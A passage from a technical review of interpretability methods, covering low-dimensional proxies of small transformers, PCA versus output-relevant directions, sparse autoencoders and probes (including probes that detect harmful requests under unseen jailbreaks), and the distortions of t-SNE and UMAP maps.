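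The trained models also had two layers. In the second layer, each position had a query and a key, both lists of 32 numbers. The inner product of one position's query and another's key determined how strongly the first position attended to the second. Friedman and colleagues collected the queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and plotted them along the leading singular vectors. The direction of each point corresponded to depth and its distance from the origin to position in the string, while the third component separated odd depths from even ones. The plots suggested that the models had learned something close to the hand-written program.

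### Running the summary in place of the network

They then turned the summary into a working model by projecting every key and query onto the first few singular vectors before the second layer computed its attention, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They compared this simplified proxy with the original on three kinds of new strings. "Seen structures" have a pattern of opening and closing brackets that occurs in the training set, but with different bracket types. "Unseen structures" have new patterns, and "greater depth" strings are nested more deeply than those in training.

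A second simplification, one-hot attention, gives all the attention to the key with the highest score. It does not need to be fitted to data.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Proxy with four dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | 100% | Almost always agrees | Agrees closely |
| Unseen structures | Nearly 100% | Agrees clearly less often | Agrees closely |
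| Greater depth | About 75% | Agrees clearly less often | Differs, and is slightly more accurate |

On seen structures, four of the 32 dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the original model's predictions. An analyst who checked only these strings would have good reason to trust the summary, but would wrongly predict that the model fails on many unseen structures. Replacing each key and query with the nearest of a few cluster centres led to the same kind of error.

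One-hot attention erred in the other direction, by avoiding some of the original model's failures. At greater depths, the original often gives the right bracket the most attention but also gives too much to others, and one-hot attention sets the attention to those others to zero. Someone who studied only the one-hot version would overlook these failures.

### What the proxy missed

When the low-dimensional proxy made errors on unseen structures, it usually attended to an earlier position than the original did, and the two positions differed by an even number. Friedman and colleagues conclude that the leading directions capture coarse features, such as whether a depth is odd or even, but lose some of the information that distinguishes one odd depth from another.

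A made-up example with two-dimensional keys shows how this can happen. Let the keys for depths 8, 9, 10 and 11 be (−3, −1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (3, 1). If all four depths are equally common, the first coordinate has variance 9 and the second has variance 1, so the first accounts for 90% of the variance. The query (3, 1), which should match depth 11, has an inner product of 10 with the key for depth 11 and 8 with the key for depth 9. Attention grows exponentially with the inner product, so the key for depth 11 gets 88% of the attention and the key for depth 9 gets nearly all of the rest. If only the first coordinate is kept, both inner products are 9 and the two keys get half the attention each.

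However, the first coordinate is enough to find the right key in a string that contains only depths 10 and 11, so a test set of such strings would not reveal that anything is missing.

Even a proxy with eight dimensions did poorly on strings of depth 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. At shallower depths, both models made similar mistakes, such as attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. The proxy could therefore help explain some of the original's errors within the training range, but not its behaviour beyond that range.

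One likely reason is that the singular vectors came from training strings, whose brackets are nested at most ten deep. The hidden states for these strings would hardly vary along directions that the network uses only for deeper brackets, so SVD would drop those directions. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the summary to a wider range of strings might help. This would not fully solve the problem, because a feature can be present in the data and still account for little variance.

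### Code completion

The same team also trained larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and tested the resulting proxy on Java and on three languages the models were not trained on: JavaScript, PHP and Go. For characters that the original model predicted correctly, the proxy made the same prediction more often on Java than on the other languages, whatever the number of dimensions.

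The difference was small for spaces and Java keywords, which the model can often predict from nearby text. It was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on these words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. This head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the model copy what came next. Such copying depends on an exact match, so it plausibly needs more dimensions.

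The proxy is sometimes about as faithful on unfamiliar data as on familiar data. For Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, agreement between the proxy and the model was about as high as for ordinary ones, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next. When the task was to translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the proxies were equally faithful for new combinations of a known verb but slightly less faithful for longer commands. All these models are small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect simplifying several together could cause larger errors.

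### Features with little variance

A network's behaviour can depend heavily on a feature that barely shows up in PCA. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to compute two yes-or-no features of the same input, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly non-linear. The network computes both perfectly on new inputs, using a weighted sum of its last hidden layer's activations for each. Yet the linear feature explains over 50% of that layer's variance and the non-linear one only about 5%. In a plot of the leading components, the points cluster clearly by the linear feature and show little sign of the non-linear one.

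*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) measures a feature's share of the variance by how well a linear regression can predict the activations from that feature alone. Easy features have a larger share than hard ones, partly because networks tend to learn them first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a non-linear feature in several non-equivalent ways, which tends to spread its variance over more directions. If a feature shows no clusters, that is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores it.

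### Directions with little effect

A direction is not necessarily important to a model's predictions just because the activations vary a lot along it. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, studied six language models, including the smallest GPT-2. Two directions account for 90% of the variance in the 768 activations of this model's final layer, but removing the variation along them had practically no effect on its predictions for a sample passage.

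Keeping only the top 32 components, which held 99% of the variance, made the model much worse at predicting text. Its perplexity rose from 29 to 269. A perplexity of 29 means that the model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a real text no better than if it were guessing among 29 equally likely options.

Quemy also pushed the activations by the same small distance in different directions and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Pushing along the eight directions chosen for their effect on the output changed the predictions by an average of 6.0 nats (a unit for the difference between two probability distributions). The change was 0.56 nats for eight random directions and 0.12 for the eight with the most variance.

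GPT-2 is an extreme case. The variance in the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models is spread over many more directions, and PCA preserved their predictions about as well as a method that ranks directions by their effect on the output scores. But 32 dimensions were far too few to preserve the predictions with either method. All six models needed 70% to 90% of their dimensions to keep perplexity within 5% of the original. These figures are upper limits, because a better compression method might need fewer dimensions.

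The number of dimensions also depends on what the summary has to preserve. In GPT-2, six coordinates from a middle layer were enough to predict most of the variation in the model's uncertainty about the next word, while preserving the full prediction took hundreds. This matters for classifiers because they usually choose among far fewer options than a language model. If a network computes ten class scores as weighted sums of its last hidden layer, its choice of class depends on at most nine directions in that layer. These directions are the differences between the classes' weights, so anyone with access to the network can calculate them exactly, whereas PCA may miss them.

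Variance is often a better indicator of which components matter than it is in GPT-2. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences generated by a process with a hidden state. About 64 to 128 principal components of the activations held most of the information about which state was likely. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) found that in the later layers of an image classifier, a few leading components gave 90% of the classification accuracy while holding only 20% to 40% of the variance. In the middle layers, though, low-variance components improved the results of one kind of classifier.

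The choice of matrix to decompose also matters. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) inserted concepts into a model's activations and applied SVD to the resulting change instead of to the activations themselves. Removing the five leading directions of this change had nearly the same effect as removing all of it. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) chooses directions by their influence on later layers. In the middle layer of its test networks, it included three directions that seemed irrelevant to the output, compared with about 14 for PCA.

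### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also learns to reconstruct activations, but it increases the number of dimensions, so it isn't a method of dimensionality reduction. For one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, a typical SAE turns 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, of which perhaps 100 or 200 are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, whereas a principal component usually mixes many.

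SAEs reconstruct activations better than PCA does with the same number of active features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compared SAEs that use 64 features at a time with 64 principal components and with an adaptive version of PCA. The SAEs did better than both but still left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained.

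They excluded the first component because it can make a poor reconstruction look good. In many language models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along one direction. If this direction holds 99% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance still explains 99.7% of the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

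A high score also doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

In real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which either the feature directions or the activity patterns stayed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's knowledge. The usual scores therefore hardly distinguish learned features from partly random ones.

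### Do sparse features make better classifiers?

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. If SAE features match the concepts the model uses, a simple probe built on a few of them should work well, especially with little data or on unfamiliar inputs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. They compared SAE probes with alternatives including logistic regression on all the activations, regression on principal components, and small neural networks.

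For each of 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. An SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also didn't help when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

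Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes often did worse than logistic regression on data that differed from their training data. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations (0.5 is chance). It did not respond to the French words for "living room" at all.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind obtained similar results for recognizing harmful requests. They tested the probes on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on these. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data, and one with about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new data. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction was also significantly worse, which suggests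 that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) also found a gap between linear probes and SAEs on artificial data with known features, so the gap can arise without messy language data. Linear probes trained with labels reached an F1 score of 0.974 (1 is perfect), and the best SAE reached about 0.88.

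Most of the evidence in favour of SAEs comes from cases where they helped researchers find things nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues used them to notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. Kantamneni and colleagues used them to discover that the computer-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, although logistic regression could also have revealed this. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a single SAE feature did considerably better than logistic regression on the sentences with wrong labels.

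Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that this distinction explains the conflicting results, because SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones. This seems reasonable, since someone has to think of a concept before a probe can be trained on labels for it. But discoveries should also be reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of SAEs for GPT-2 by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. When they removed the first principal component before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top features that recurred rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

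### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Researchers often display hidden states on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods are designed to keep neighbouring points together, but not to preserve distances in general.

For each point, t-SNE converts the distance d to every other point into a neighbour probability proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). It then arranges the points on a map so that probabilities calculated from the map match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP instead links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points so that linked ones are close together.

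t-SNE chooses the width σ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. If one cluster is ten times as wide as another but otherwise identical, its σ is also ten times as large, so d/σ and the probabilities within the cluster are the same in both. The map therefore shows them at about the same size. *t-viSNE* (2020) demonstrates this with three clusters in five dimensions that have different spreads but look almost identical on the map.

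Distances between clusters are unreliable for a related reason. At a distance of 10σ, exp(−d²/2σ²) is about 10⁻²², and at 20σ it is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Both are practically zero, so almost nothing in the method makes it draw clusters separated by 20σ further apart than clusters separated by 10σ.

Some distortion is unavoidable on any flat map. Four points in three dimensions can all be equally far from each other, but on a plane the largest distance between four points is always at least 41% greater than the smallest. PCA never lengthens a distance, so a gap between two groups in a PCA plot also exists in the full space, though groups that overlap in the plot may be far apart there. t-SNE and UMAP can lengthen distances, so a gap in their maps may not exist in the full space.

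These maps can also misrepresent the clusters themselves. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) is about maps that make groups look more distinct than they are, but it also cites evidence that t-SNE has failed to show clear clusters in real datasets. It also cites Chari and Pachter, who found that t-SNE and UMAP maps of gene activity in single cells were highly distorted and often misrepresented which cells were neighbours. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) warns that outliers and dense areas on a t-SNE map may not exist in the original data. In one of its examples, misclassified inputs and modified versions of them overlap on the map, which hides the differences an analyst would want to see.

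People usually defend such maps as tools for exploration only. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, says that distances between cell types on a UMAP map are meaningless and that the layout can change from one run to the next. It still recommends the map for a first impression of how many cell types there are. This is sensible if someone checks the impression by other means, as when developers group a classifier's failures and then look at the images.

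*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters even when the reduction method doesn't preserve them. It also repeats advice against running statistical tests on the reduced data. It describes t-SNE and UMAP as more suitable than PCA for finding clusters, though many researchers use PCA for this anyway.

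*Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes a general trade-off between separating clusters and preserving the distances between them. As a compromise, it proposes finding the clusters first, mapping each separately, and then arranging them so that their relative distances remain meaningful.

### How to check a summary

The most direct check is to run the proxy in place of the original model, as Friedman and colleagues did. This check should compare the two models' answers to each input, not their accuracies. The results for GPT-2 show that measuring the share of variance the proxy keeps is not a substitute for this comparison.

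A second check is to change the activations along a direction and observe the output, which can correct a wrong guess about what the direction does. In a chat version of the language model LLaMA, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) removed the top principal component at one layer. The model then gave its answer directly, without the usual format, so the component seemed to control presentation more than content. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) divided the variance of a model's intermediate "thoughts" into components and found the division uninformative by itself. When the researchers intervened, the most influential thoughts depended most on the residual, the part that the other components did not explain.

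The size of an effect is hard to interpret without a baseline. Quemy used random directions as the baseline and found that the high-variance directions had less influence than the random ones.

Interventions can mislead when components cancel out. Suppose one component adds 5 to a class score and another subtracts 5. A test that removes both would count them as unimportant because the score stays the same, although removing either one alone changes it by 5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore requires that removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant components leaves the output unchanged. Cancellation can also make a feature look more meaningful than it is. Delisle and Tan found that removing an important SAE feature did damage mainly because it left other features uncancelled.

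Finally, analysts should test the proxy on data unlike those used to construct it, since that is where they most need its predictions. The test data should differ in the way that matters for the intended use. The proxy with one-hot attention matched the original model on unseen bracket structures but not at greater nesting depth, so passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. The compact proofs for small transformers avoid this limitation, but only for very simple tasks.
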